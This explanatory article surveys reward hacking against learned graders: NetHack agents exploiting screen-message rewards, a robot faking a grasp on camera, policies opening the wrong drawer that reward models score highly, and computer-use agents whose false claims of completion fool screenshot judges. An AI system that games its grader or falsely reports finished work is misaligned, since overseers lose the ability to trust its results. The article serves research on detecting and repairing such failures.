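The flaw seems to have gone unnoticed because earlier agents weren't good enough to find it. D'Oro reports that an agent trained on the task reward alone learned nothing, and one trained on the language model's reward alone never found the Oracle. Only agents trained on both rewards found the exploit, and a slightly reworded prompt for Llama 2 produced an agent that went down the levels to look for the real Oracle instead.

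The lack of a reported exploit for a MiniHack event is therefore only weak evidence that the event is sound. However, MiniHack episodes last 200 steps by default and don't spawn random monsters, so an agent has far less opportunity to find an exploit this elaborate.

Klissarov and colleagues also tried a repaired task, in which success counts only if the agent isn't hallucinating. Their agent still solved it, though less often. The repair blocks the known exploit but keeps the symbol check. Comparing the agent's position with the Oracle's position in the game engine would remove the dependence on what the screen shows.

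Dharna and colleagues describe a similar problem in Minecraft. An OpenAI agent learned to click an item in the recipe book and close the inventory too early, which made the item appear in the inventory even though the agent hadn't crafted it. The reward function counted the item, but the agent couldn't use it. OpenAI's researchers thought this was the main reason the agent failed to learn even the steps needed for a pickaxe.

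### Scores kept by the game

NetHack also keeps a score, based on things like the depth reached, enemies killed and gold collected. In Cupiał and colleagues' training runs, the reward was the change in this score. NLE reports the score in the same list of numbers as the agent's coordinates, and it has the same advantage, because making a monster look like the Oracle doesn't add points.

NLE's own eating task also uses a number instead of text. It rewards the increase in the character's nutrition, which the engine tracks. This is better evidence that the agent has eaten, but it doesn't show what the agent ate.

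The Arcade Learning Environment, a popular collection of Atari games for reinforcement learning, has a short piece of code for each game that reads the score from the emulated console's memory instead of the screen. The difference from NLE is smaller than it sounds, since both take the number from the game's own record. A grader needs a number that can't change unless the underlying fact changes, and an accurate copy in the observation is about as good for this as the original.

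An accurate score can still be a poor goal. Küttler and colleagues point out that expert players can win NetHack while minimising their score. *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* adds that monsters keep appearing on every level, so agents that maximise the score often stay on the easy levels and kill them. Since the score has no upper limit, a perfect score-maximiser would never finish the game. The article proposes rewarding the agent for each new map tile it sees, because the total reward would at least be finite. Cupiał and colleagues kept the score as their reward but also measured progress by the highest dungeon and experience levels reached.

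### What a better event would need

MiniHack probably uses screen text for rewards because it was convenient. NLE leaves the rules of NetHack unchanged, and the message line is already part of the observation. A message template with a blank for the name works for hundreds of items or monsters, and a researcher can add an event in one line of Python.

An eat event based on the engine would take more work. Somebody would have to change NetHack's C code to record each completed meal, including the type of food, and pass that record to Python. The labyrinth would also need an identifier for the target apple, because the agent could eat a different one from its pack. Location events would be easier, since the engine tracks the terrain under the agent. Küttler and colleagues note that NLE's low-level interface already gives access to many of the game's internals, although the standard wrapper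 exposes only some of them.

An easier improvement is to use more of the observations. MiniHack gives every event the previous observation and the agent's action, but the message event ignores both. When the agent tries to eat something off the floor, the game first shows a prompt such as "There is an apple here; eat it?" An event that stored this prompt and the agent's "y" could distinguish an apple from a pear when "Core dumped." appears. It would still depend on the screen and might still be wrong when the agent is hallucinating, but it would fix the most obvious error without changing the game.

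## Robots rewarded from camera images

Researchers who train physical robots often compute the reward from camera images because they usually can't read the state of the world directly. A MiniHack designer can, with some work, get that state from the game engine instead of relying on the screen.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) includes an early example of how this can go wrong. OpenAI and DeepMind showed a person two short video clips of an agent at a time and asked which came closer to the goal. Their algorithm fitted a reward function to the person's choices, trained the agent on it, and selected the pairs with the most uncertain predictions for the person to compare next. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 answers.

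Another simulated robot was supposed to grasp items but learned to move its hand between the camera and the item, which looked like a grasp on video. A single camera view gives little information about depth, so a hand in front of an object can look much like a hand around it.

OpenAI dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the human evaluators judge depth. They were still watching video, but they could now tell the two situations apart.

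### Success classifiers

Comparing clips takes up a lot of a person's time, so many robotics researchers train a success classifier instead. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, describe the usual recipe. The user collects images of successes and failures, and a neural network learns to output the probability that a new image shows a success. The robot's *policy*, the rule that turns what it observes into actions, then receives the reward

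r = log p(success | image).

Because of the logarithm, going from 1% to 10% earns as much reward as going from 10% to 100%. This gives the robot some credit for getting closer long before it succeeds.

The classifier has only learned to separate the images in its training set. On images unlike those, its output is more or less arbitrary, and some of them will get a high probability by accident. A robot trained without the classifier would rarely produce such an image, but a policy trained on the classifier's output is optimized for high probabilities, so it tends to find them. Singh and colleagues say that the only complete protection is a set of failure images covering every situation the robot could get into, which nobody can collect in advance.

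In one simulation in *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a four-legged robot had to crawl to a goal 3 metres away. Its policies were trained on a classifier whose examples of failure came from a robot moving at random. They ended 2.71 metres from the goal on average, so the robot had made little progress. When the robot only had to reach the goal once instead of staying there, they ended 3.93 metres away, further than where they started.

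Their remedy, VICE, keeps retraining the classifier, using the states the current policy visits as examples of failure. If the policy finds an image that fools the classifier, that image soon becomes a training example labelled "failure". With VICE, the four-legged robot ended about 0.6 metres from the goal in both versions of the task. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which presents a software package for training real robots, compares the process to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces fakes and another learns to spot them.

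An obvious objection is that VICE also labels the policy's real successes as failures. This does less damage than one might expect, because similar images appear among the user's examples of success. In a simplified version with equal numbers of both labels, the best possible classifier outputs

p(x) = e(x) / (e(x) + v(x)),

where e(x) is how common image x is among the user's examples and v(x) is how common it is among the policy's visits. If an image merely fools the classifier, e(x) is zero and the output drops to zero. If an image shows a real success and is equally common in both sets, the output is 1/2, so the policy still has a reason to go there.

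This depends on the examples covering every kind of success. If a robot puts a book into a shelf slot that none of the examples show, the classifier will learn to treat this as a failure. VICE therefore needs on the order of 50,000 example images, according to Singh and colleagues.

Singh and colleagues reduce that number by asking a user to label some images. At regular intervals, the robot shows the user the image that the classifier has scored highest since the last question, and the user says whether it shows a success. Singh and colleagues found that this worked better than asking about the images the classifier was least certain about. The classifier doesn't need to be accurate on every image as long as it stops giving high scores to failures, and those mistakes are all among its high-scoring images.

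They tried both remedies on a real robot arm, using 80 success images for each task and asking the user 25 to 75 questions. The table gives success rates over 10 trials.

| Task | Plain classifier | Questions only | Policy's states as failures only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

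The difference between the first and last columns is too large to be luck, even with only ten trials. But neither remedy gives the grader a new kind of evidence. The user who answers the questions sees the same image as the classifier, and would probably have accepted the 2017 robot's fake grasp too.

Plain classifiers can also work well. SERL offers VICE as an option, but its cable-routing and object-moving robots trained on plain classifiers and succeeded in all 100 test trials. They started from 20 human demonstrations and trained for less than two hours, so they may have had little chance to find the classifier's mistakes.

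*PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, 2026) is a recent NVIDIA system for teaching robots assembly tasks, such as inserting a memory module into a computer. The robot gets a reward of 1 when a classifier estimates from wrist-camera images that the probability of success is above 0.85, and 0 otherwise. Each task has its own classifier, trained on about 1,500 success images and 3,000 failure images and then frozen. Johannsmeier and Narang deliberately included failures that look like successes, such as a part that is only halfway in or touches the wrong slot. They report final success rates of 98% to 100%. A person also watched the training and took over when the robot went wrong, so the classifier wasn't the only safeguard.

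### Reward models for many tasks

Someone has to collect thousands of images for each new classifier. To avoid this, researchers have built general reward models, which can score many different tasks from a video and an instruction in words. These models are VLM judges with extra training on videos of robots.

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained models to rate a robot's progress from 1 to 5 using video of the whole attempt. Most collections of robot videos contain mainly successes, so they had to create failures by pairing a successful video with an instruction it doesn't satisfy or by cutting the video off early.

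Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained *Robometer* on more than a million trajectories from 21 types of robot. For each frame, it estimates the robot's progress and the probability that the robot has completed the task. They also trained it to identify which of two videos shows the better attempt, which allowed them to use failed attempts that nobody had scored.

In three simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues found that reward models that were more accurate on videos they hadn't seen tended to produce better policies when used for training (a correlation of 0.83). They concluded that accuracy on a fixed set of videos is a good guide to how useful a reward model will be in training.

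Liang and colleagues trained a real robot on RoboReward's scores. The model often gave the maximum score when the robot did the wrong task, such as picking up the wrong object. This ended attempts too early and reinforced the mistake. The robot's success rate rose from 20% to 55%, compared with 85% when it trained on Robometer's scores.

### Opening the wrong drawer

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), a different team from SERL's, found that Robometer makes the same kind of error, and that training can amplify it while everything a developer would normally check seems fine. They worked mostly in simulation, so they could reward a policy from images and still measure what it did from the simulator's state.

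In their drawer task, the instruction is to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. An attempt is a success if the middle drawer ends up at least 54 mm open. If it doesn't, and the robot has opened the upper drawer by more than another 20 mm, the attempt is a *wrong-object failure*. The rest are "other failures", and in most of these the robot makes little progress on anything. The reward model gets eight frames from a separate camera and has no access to these measurements. The reward is Robometer's success probability at the last frame.

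The policy is a diffusion policy, which generates each short sequence of movements by refining random noise in steps. Luo and colleagues first trained it on demonstrations of the drawer task and then fine-tuned it by reinforcement learning over 5,040 attempts. As a control, they repeated the fine-tuning on the same policy but replaced Robometer with the true degree of completion, which is how far the middle drawer is open as a fraction of 54 mm. They tested every policy on the same 512 starting conditions.

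Before fine-tuning, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and had a wrong-object failure in 14.1%. The table shows how these rates changed, in percentage points.

| Reward used in training | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Training with Robometer made the policy open the middle drawer more often, but it increased openings of the wrong drawer just as much. Training with the true reward produced more successes and no clear change in wrong-object failures. The difference is unlikely to be chance, since wrong-object failures rose by at least 9.2 points in every Robometer run and by at most 4.1 in every control run. If the choice of reward made no difference, the two groups of five runs would separate completely in only 2 of the 252 possible groupings, or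 about 0.8% of the time. Three more runs with each reward gave a similar result.

The rise in successes is also less impressive than it looks, because in about half of the extra successes across all eight Robometer runs, the robot opened the upper drawer as well as the middle one. With the true reward, it did this in about a quarter of the extra successes.

Luo and colleagues also used Robometer as Liang and colleagues recommend. In this setup, the robot is penalized for every step, gets credit for predicted progress, and stops once the success probability exceeds 0.6. Wrong-object failures rose by 11.1 points. In a related set of drawer attempts, 89% of wrong-object failures passed this stopping test, compared with 73% of successes. The wrong-object failures also tended to pass earlier, so the robot received fewer step penalties.

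The policies behaved similarly on a physical robot. Luo and colleagues built a full-scale copy of the simulated cabinet and ran 120 trials with each type of policy, without further training.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Fine-tuned on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Fine-tuned on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The size of the 14.2-point gap between the last two rates of wrong-object failure is quite uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points. The experiment also shows only that a habit learned in simulation carries over to a real robot, not what would happen if the robot trained on real images. However, Robometer did give wrong-object failures in the real videos a higher average score (0.59) than successes (0.34).

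The policy misleads the grader without touching the camera. In the theory of input tampering, the agent makes its view of the world false, as with the fake diamonds. Here, the image correctly shows the upper drawer open and the middle drawer shut, and anyone looking at it could see the mistake. A better grader could therefore fix the problem using the same images, whereas in 2017 the images themselves had to change. The policy still has write access, because it can produce images that Robometer accepts without opening the right drawer.

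### Why two standard checks pass

A developer testing a reward model would probably check that it separates successes from failures and that the policy's success rate rises during training. Robometer passes both checks on the drawer task.

A common measure for the first check is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A perfect grader has an AUROC of 1, and one that guesses has 0.5. On the initial policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC was .850. When Luo and colleagues compared successes with wrong-object failures only, it was .539, so Robometer could barely tell them apart.

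The first number hides the second because wrong-object failures are a small share of all failures. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 were other failures, and Robometer's AUROC against the other failures was .914. The overall figure is the weighted average of the two:

(72/424) × .539 + (352/424) × .914 ≈ .850.

A grader could have an acceptable overall AUROC even if it always scored the wrong drawer above the right one. Luo and colleagues got a result close to this with a second starting policy, which had already had some training on learned rewards. Over all the attempts in that experiment, the AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures was .372, so Robometer usually scored the wrong drawer higher, but the overall AUROC was still .813.

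The second check misses the problem because the new wrong-object failures mostly replace other failures, not successes. Luo and colleagues compared what the second policy did from the same starting conditions before and after training on Robometer. Across five runs, 302 other failures became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures, while only 45 successes became wrong-object failures. The success rate therefore shows the improvement but not the new wrong-object failures.

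To find out what determined Robometer's scores, Luo and colleagues gave it the same videos with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", all the scores fell to almost zero, so the instruction does affect them. With "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer still scored higher on average (0.75) than those that opened the top drawer (0.60). The scores depend on whether the instruction is to open a drawer, but little on which drawer it names. RoboReward-8B also scored the wrong drawer higher, by a smaller margin.

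Luo and colleagues suggest training reward models on more videos in which the robot does the right thing to the wrong object. This seems sensible, but a few such examples may not be enough, because RoboReward's training data already included successful videos paired with instructions that the videos narrowly fail to satisfy.

### Which outcomes training makes more common

The drawer results can seem puzzling, since Robometer gave successes a slightly higher average score than wrong-object failures. Why didn't training favour the successes? Luo and colleagues explain this with a standard result about reinforcement learning. Suppose that an algorithm maximises

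E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The first term is the average score of the new policy π. The second is a penalty for moving away from the initial policy π₀. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two policies differ, and β sets how much each unit of difference costs. The policy that maximises this produces each trajectory τ with probability

π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β).

Optimization multiplies the old probability of each trajectory by exp(score/β), then rescales the results so they add up to 1. If all trajectories with the same outcome have the same score, the rule also applies directly to outcomes.

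This example uses the drawer policy's real starting shares and a β of 0.5. The scores are illustrative but close to Robometer's actual averages.

| Outcome | Starting share | Score | exp(score/0.5) | Share × factor | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.70 | 4.06 | 69.7 | 31% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.65 | 3.67 | 51.7 | 23% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.20 | 1.49 | 102.5 | 46% |

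Wrong-object failures grow from 14% to 23% of attempts even though successes score higher. An outcome becomes more common if its factor is higher than the average factor, which is about 2.24 here. Most attempts are other failures with low scores, which keep the average down, so successes and wrong-object failures both become more common as these other failures become rarer. When β is large, so that training changes the policy only a little, an outcome grows if its average score is higher than the average over all attempts. In this example, wrong-object failures score 0.65 and the average attempt scores about 0.35.

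If the reward model scored wrong-object failures at 0.20, like the other failures, their share would fall to about 11% and the share of successes would rise to 36%. Successes therefore don't have to score far above wrong-object failures in absolute terms, as long as wrong-object failures don't score much higher than a typical attempt.

Optimizing harder doesn't reliably help. With the scores in the table and β at 0.1, wrong-object failures would reach 33%. They would fall to 6% only at a much lower β, such as 0.02, where the small advantage of successes would dominate. In practice, scores also vary within each outcome, and strong optimization favours the attempts with the highest scores. For the second starting policy and the policies trained from it, 13 of the 16 highest-scoring attempts were wrong-object failures.

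Luo and colleagues observed this in a smaller experiment, where the policy could choose only among 24 fixed noise sequences. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. A developer would at least notice this, because the success rate drops sharply.

The rule is only approximate for full fine-tuning, because it can only make existing behaviour more or less common, while fine-tuning can also produce new behaviour. When Luo and colleagues applied it to the real scores of the initial policy's 512 attempts, it predicted that successes would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. Over eight runs, both did rise, successes by 10.0 points and wrong-object failures by 10.2, so the rule underestimated the increase in failures.

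### Stacking the wrong cube

Predicting new results is more convincing than explaining existing ones, so Luo and colleagues used the rule to make predictions for a second task. The robot has to place a bright red target cube on a wooden block. A decoy cube beside the target is either blue or nearly the same red. The initial policy was trained on demonstrations, half of which stacked the target and half the decoy. It had mostly learned to choose a cube by its position, so swapping the two cubes usually changed which one it stacked.

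A wrong-object failure on the drawer task can replace any other kind of attempt, but on the stacking task, choosing the decoy position means not choosing the target. Training should therefore favour whichever position has the higher-scoring stacks.

Robometer happened to give higher scores to stacks from one of the two positions. With the near-red decoy in that position, wrong stacks averaged 0.67 and correct ones 0.55, so Luo and colleagues predicted that wrong stacks would become more common. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69%. When the two cubes swapped places, the researchers predicted no increase, and wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero. A third setup mixed near-red and blue decoys. Robometer scored blue stacks much lower, so its scores overall favored the target's position, and wrong stacks again fell to zero, as predicted. Training on true success removed wrong stacks in every setup.

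The second result shows that testing a reward model in only one arrangement of objects can mislead. A policy trained with Robometer succeeded 88% of the time in one arrangement, but largely because the right cube happened to be in the position for which Robometer gave higher rewards.

Developers can also apply the rule before training. They run the initial policy once, label each attempt by its outcome, score the attempts with the reward model, and see whether wrong-object failures score higher than the attempts they compete with. This check took between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a training run. Its prediction was correct in all nine experiments where Luo and colleagues applied it, and they made seven of those predictions before training.

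On a physical robot, a person could do the labelling by watching the videos. However, the check only works for failures that someone has already thought of. It also can't score a failure that the initial policy never produces, such as a trick that only appears during training.

### Re-rendering the images

If the check fails, the developer needs a different reward, such as a success classifier trained on the right labels. For the second drawer policy, Luo and colleagues trained a small classifier on 384 attempts, with labels from the simulator's state. Many of the attempts came from policies trained on learned rewards, so the data included the kinds of failures that such policies produce. Training the policy on the classifier's output raised success by 15.8 points, but wrong-object failures remained about as common. Multiplying the output by Robometer's score gave no clear further benefit.

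That classifier works for one task and needs labels. Luo and colleagues also propose a repair that needs no outcome labels, which they call a *re-rendered reward*. A wrong-object failure scores well because the robot has moved something the instruction didn't mention, so they remove that movement from the images before Robometer sees them. It works as follows:

1. The robot makes its attempt, and the simulator saves its state at each of the eight moments that Robometer will see.
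2. For each saved state, the program puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it was at the start. The robot and the named objects stay where they are.
3. The simulator draws the eight images again from these edited states.
4. Robometer scores the new images with the original instruction.

If the robot has opened the upper drawer, the new images show its arm in the same place but the drawer in its original position, so the robot appears to have achieved nothing. On the initial policy's attempts, the average score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the overall average of 0.27, while the average for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61.

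Training on this reward raised drawer successes by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost the same as training on true completion. In the stacking setup where Robometer had done the most harm, three runs ended with no wrong stacks, and the success rate rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, policies trained in simulation on the re-rendered reward had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for those trained on Robometer's ordinary scores. Both groups of policies had about the same success rate.

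Luo and colleagues checked that putting the objects back made the difference. When they redrew the images without moving anything, wrong-object failures increased as before. They also tried a simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than 1 mm. This was far too strict for the drawers, because the initial policy had nudged another drawer by at least that much in 85 of its 88 successes. Training with this rule reduced the number of successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

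The re-rendered reward is a mixture of R(s) and R(o). Robometer still scores images, but the program needs the full state to produce them. This is easy in a simulator, where the program can copy the state, edit it and draw it from any angle. In a real kitchen, a developer would instead have to track the position of every relevant object, know which ones the instruction refers to, and generate realistic images of the scene with some of the objects moved back. An image-editing model might generate the images, but the policy could then exploit that model's mistakes too.

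A developer who could track every drawer that well might not need Robometer for this task, since they could simply measure how far the middle drawer is open. Re-rendering seems more useful for tasks where it is easy to say which objects matter but hard to write a rule for success, such as folding a towel neatly. Even then, it could go wrong if the robot has to move something that the instruction doesn't mention. For example, if the instruction is to fetch a cup from a closed cupboard, the program would draw the cupboard door closed in every image, even after the robot had opened it, perhaps with the robot's arm going through it.

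It also wouldn't have helped with the 2017 robot. The object the robot only appeared to grasp was its target, so the program would have left it in place, behind the robot's hand.

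## Screenshot judges of computer-use agents

A computer-use agent operates a computer through its ordinary interface. At each step it receives a screenshot, writes a short thought, and issues an action such as a click or typed text. Researchers often grade the run by giving this record to a VLM judge. The judge therefore usually has more information than a robot's reward model, which is given only video.

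*OSReward*, a benchmark for testing screenshot judges (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026; a different team from VeriCUA's), uses a typical setup. The judge receives the user's instruction, the last five screenshots with a red circle where the agent clicked, and the agent's thoughts and actions from every step. It writes a brief justification, then a verdict of success or failure.

Under the prompt's rules, if the user asked a question, the agent has to state the answer explicitly, and a correct answer still fails if the agent guessed it instead of looking it up. A run blocked by a login wall fails even if the agent behaved sensibly. The prompt also includes a warning that the action history may wrongly record success and that a listed action may not have worked.

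Everything the judge reads is an observation, but the agent has more control over some parts than others. The computer produces the screenshots, while the agent writes its thoughts and closing message freely. Actions are in between. The log shows where the agent clicked, but not what the click achieved.

### Why live websites leave few alternatives

*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) introduced 643 tasks on 15 real websites, such as finding the price of a two-year protection plan for a games console on Amazon. An outside evaluator can't query Amazon's database to check the agent's answer. The evaluator can instead compare it with a reference answer, but only 22.3% of the tasks had one that the researchers considered stable even in the short term. The other tasks were open-ended, had too many valid answers to list, or depended on changing information such as flight prices.

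Scripts that look for a particular address or page element also soon stop working, because websites change. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, sampled 650 tasks from Mind2Web, an older collection of web tasks, and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference solutions.

Each way of avoiding live sites limits what researchers can test. Saved copies of pages are incomplete, so an agent can only follow the recorded path. Replicas of whole websites take so much work to build that they cover only a few sites. Questions whose answers never change leave out tasks that need current information and tasks where the user wants something done instead of an answer.

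People can judge live runs, but slowly. Sun and colleagues needed about 800 hours of human work to label 1,019 runs. Model judges are therefore the practical option for grading many runs on real websites.

He et al. used GPT-4V as the judge and gave it the task, the agent's final response and the last few screenshots, but not the agent's actions. Its verdicts matched those of human judges 85.3% of the time. Researchers still use this protocol, partly to keep new results comparable with old ones. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) follows it with GPT-4o as the judge and the last 15 screenshots.

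### WebJudge

By early 2025, some developers were reporting success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager's tasks. Xue and colleagues tested six agents on 300 tasks across 136 websites and had people judge every run. The best agent, OpenAI's Operator, completed 61% of the tasks, and four others each completed only about 30%.

Part of the difference came from the tasks. A simple agent that searched Google and opened one of the results could solve 51% of a sample of WebVoyager's tasks. The judge also contributed, because it relied on the agent's final response, which often contained false claims. In one run, the user wanted Nissan and Honda cars for sale near Kentwood, Michigan. The agent replied with a list of cars "near Kentwood", including one in Wisconsin and one in California.

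Xue and colleagues designed a judge called WebJudge to avoid this problem. It works in three steps:

1. A model lists the key points of the task, such as the location and minimum rating of a restaurant.
2. The model rates each screenshot from 1 to 5 for relevance and keeps those that score at least 3.
3. The model gives a verdict based on the task, the key points, the chosen screenshots and the list of actions.

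WebJudge doesn't read the final response. Its prompt is also strict about search filters. If the user wants something for less than $50 and the agent sets the filter to less than $25, the run fails, even though every result would satisfy the user.

With OpenAI's o4-mini as the model, WebJudge matched human judgments on 85.7% of runs, compared with 78.7% for WebVoyager's judge. These percentages are less impressive than they look, because if an agent succeeded on 30% of runs, a judge that failed every run would still match human judgments on 70% of them.

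### The Universal Verifier

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe a more elaborate judge from Microsoft called the Universal Verifier. They designed it around four principles:

1. The judge should use a rubric with specific criteria that don't overlap. A model writes the rubric from the task alone, before anything has read the run. When one model call wrote and scored the rubric together, it tended to choose criteria that matched what the agent had done.
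2. Process and outcome should have separate scores. The process score is the points earned divided by the points available. The outcome is a yes-or-no verdict on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that hits a login wall can get full marks for process and still fail on outcome.
3. The process score should penalize only failures that the agent could have avoided, and each mistake only once. In one task, the agent had to find the member of NSYNC or the Backstreet Boys with the longest surname and report his net worth. It picked Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick and lost points for that, but not for then reporting Timberlake's net worth.
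4. The judge should consider every screenshot. The verifier rates each one against each criterion, then examines the most relevant screenshots for each criterion separately.

Unlike WebJudge, the Universal Verifier reads the agent's final response, so it can catch an agent that finds the requested information but never passes it on. To reduce errors from false claims, it scores the rubric twice, first from the agent's text alone and then with the screenshots, which take precedence if the two disagree. It caught one agent reporting that a model had improved an image-captioning score by 6.2%, when the abstract on the agent's screen gave 2.8%. This process requires many model calls, with 65 in one typical run with 47 screenshots.

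Rosset and colleagues compared the three judges on two sets of runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent. Microsoft's annotators labelled 140 runs, and annotators hired through the company Browserbase labelled another 106. The table shows the share of failed runs that each judge accepted and the share of successful runs that it rejected.

| Judge | Model | False acceptance, Microsoft | False rejection, Microsoft | False acceptance, Browserbase | False rejection, Browserbase |
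|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

The Universal Verifier rarely accepts a failed run, but it rejects almost a third of successful ones. Rosset and colleagues attribute its advantage over two older judges to its design rather than its stronger model, but the model accounts for part of the reduction in false acceptances. On Microsoft's runs, switching WebVoyager's judge to GPT-5.2 alone cut its false acceptances from 45% to 10%. The switch also made both older judges reject many more successes. With the same model, the Universal Verifier made fewer errors of both kinds than either judge on Microsoft's runs, which supports the claim that its design helps.

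Rosset and colleagues also report that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. They measure this with Cohen's κ,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The verifier's κ with the human labels was 0.64 on Microsoft's runs and 0.58 on Browserbase's, where two annotators had a κ of 0.53 to 0.57 with each other.

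The Browserbase annotators judged each run twice, before and after seeing the verifier's verdict and reasoning. The verifier's agreement with their first judgments (κ = 0.39) was well below the annotators' agreement with each other at that stage (κ = 0.57). Its agreement with their second judgments rose to 0.63. The claim of human-level agreement therefore seems to depend on labels that the verifier had influenced.

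This influence may have improved the labels. Of the 34 outcome judgments that changed, 31 went from success to failure, and some were clearly corrections. In one task, the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The annotator was inclined to trust the result because the agent had set the right filters, until the verifier flagged a cheaper car in the same list. But some annotators may have simply deferred to a detailed and confident explanation, and the counts don't show how often this happened.

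### OSReward

Rosset and colleagues had people label runs from a single web agent, while OSReward has 1,019 runs on websites, Android, Ubuntu and Windows. Its agents used models from the Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen families, and some runs lasted 100 steps. People wrote or checked every instruction, and about 800 of 1,500 candidates passed screening.

Three annotators labelled each run independently after reading all of its screenshots, thoughts and actions. All three agreed on 75% of the runs. Two senior reviewers discussed the rest and discarded those with quality problems. The final set contains 440 successes and 579 failures.

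These labels are careful, but the annotators worked from observations too. If an agent left an edit unsaved and the record didn't show it, the annotators and the judge could both mark the task as successful, and the benchmark would count the judge as correct. The accuracy figures therefore measure how well a judge matches a careful human reader of the same record, and may miss errors that only an inspection of the machine would reveal.

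Sun and colleagues tested 27 models as judges. The table shows some of them, with error rates calculated from the study's results. The "hard" columns cover a subset of 284 runs, described below.

| Judge | Accuracy | False acceptance | False rejection | Accuracy, hard | False acceptance, hard | False rejection, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 11.1% | 8.9% | 69.7% | 30.3% | 30.2% |
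| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 12.2% | 8.2% | 67.3% | 32.3% | 33.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 19.7% | 2.5% | 59.2% | 54.5% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9% | 7.8% | 27.0% | 63.0% | 22.7% | 69.8% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 31.0% | 3.2% | 39.4% | 82.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 53.7% | 0.2% | 31.1% | 98.5% | 1.2% |

The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was right on 89.7% of the runs, just under the 90% that Sun and colleagues give as a common target for training. That model dates from May 2026, so newer ones may well do better.

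The hard subset is mostly runs that the annotators disagreed on. About 70% of the subset's runs are failures, many of which look like completed tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.7% on it, the same score a judge would get by always answering "fail". Its verdicts are still informative, because it was right on about 70% of the successes and 70% of the failures, whereas the constant judge would get every success wrong. Its accuracy would also be higher on ordinary runs, since Sun and colleagues chose these for being difficult.

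Across all judges, false acceptances outnumbered false rejections three to one. The benchmark contains more failures than successes, but this explains only a little of the gap, since equal error rates would have given a ratio of about 1.3 to one. Most judges are therefore lenient, but a few are not. GPT-5.2, for example, rejected 27% of successes and accepted only 8% of failures. The Universal Verifier runs on GPT-5.2, so the verifier's strictness may come partly from that model.

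In two-thirds of all errors, the judge accepted an incomplete task, usually after the agent had claimed to be finished. In one example, the agent was supposed to run the command "git status" in a terminal. The command never appeared on the screen, but several judges accepted the run based on the agent's account of its work. Sun and colleagues write that accepting incomplete tasks is the most common error of every judge, but this conflicts with their own results for GPT-5.2, where only about 45 of 164 errors were false acceptances of any kind.

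On the hard subset, the judges were worst at detecting failures in which the agent misread the screen, followed by those in which it clicked or typed the wrong thing. They were better at detecting bad plans, which the agent's own text tends to reveal.

Sun and colleagues also asked the judges to grade the quality of successful runs, meaning their efficiency and whether they had side effects the user hadn't asked for. The judges were much worse at this. The best scored 63.5% on a measure where giving every run the same grade would score 50%.

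When judges were compared with the scripted checks of three existing benchmarks, the best ones agreed with the scripts on nearly 90% of Android tasks but disagreed on about a quarter of desktop tasks. In 88% of the disagreements on OSWorld, the judge accepted a run that the script rejected. Scripts make mistakes too, so some of these runs may have been successes, but judges also leaned towards accepting runs in the human-labelled data.

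### Removing parts of the judge's input

To find out which evidence the judges used, Sun and colleagues reran 12 of them with parts of the input changed or removed.

| Change | Effect on accuracy | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Different selection of screenshots, or no red circle | Less than half a point, or no loss | 5–7% |
| No thoughts | −1.8 points | 11.6% |
| No thoughts or actions | −7.2 points | 22.7% |

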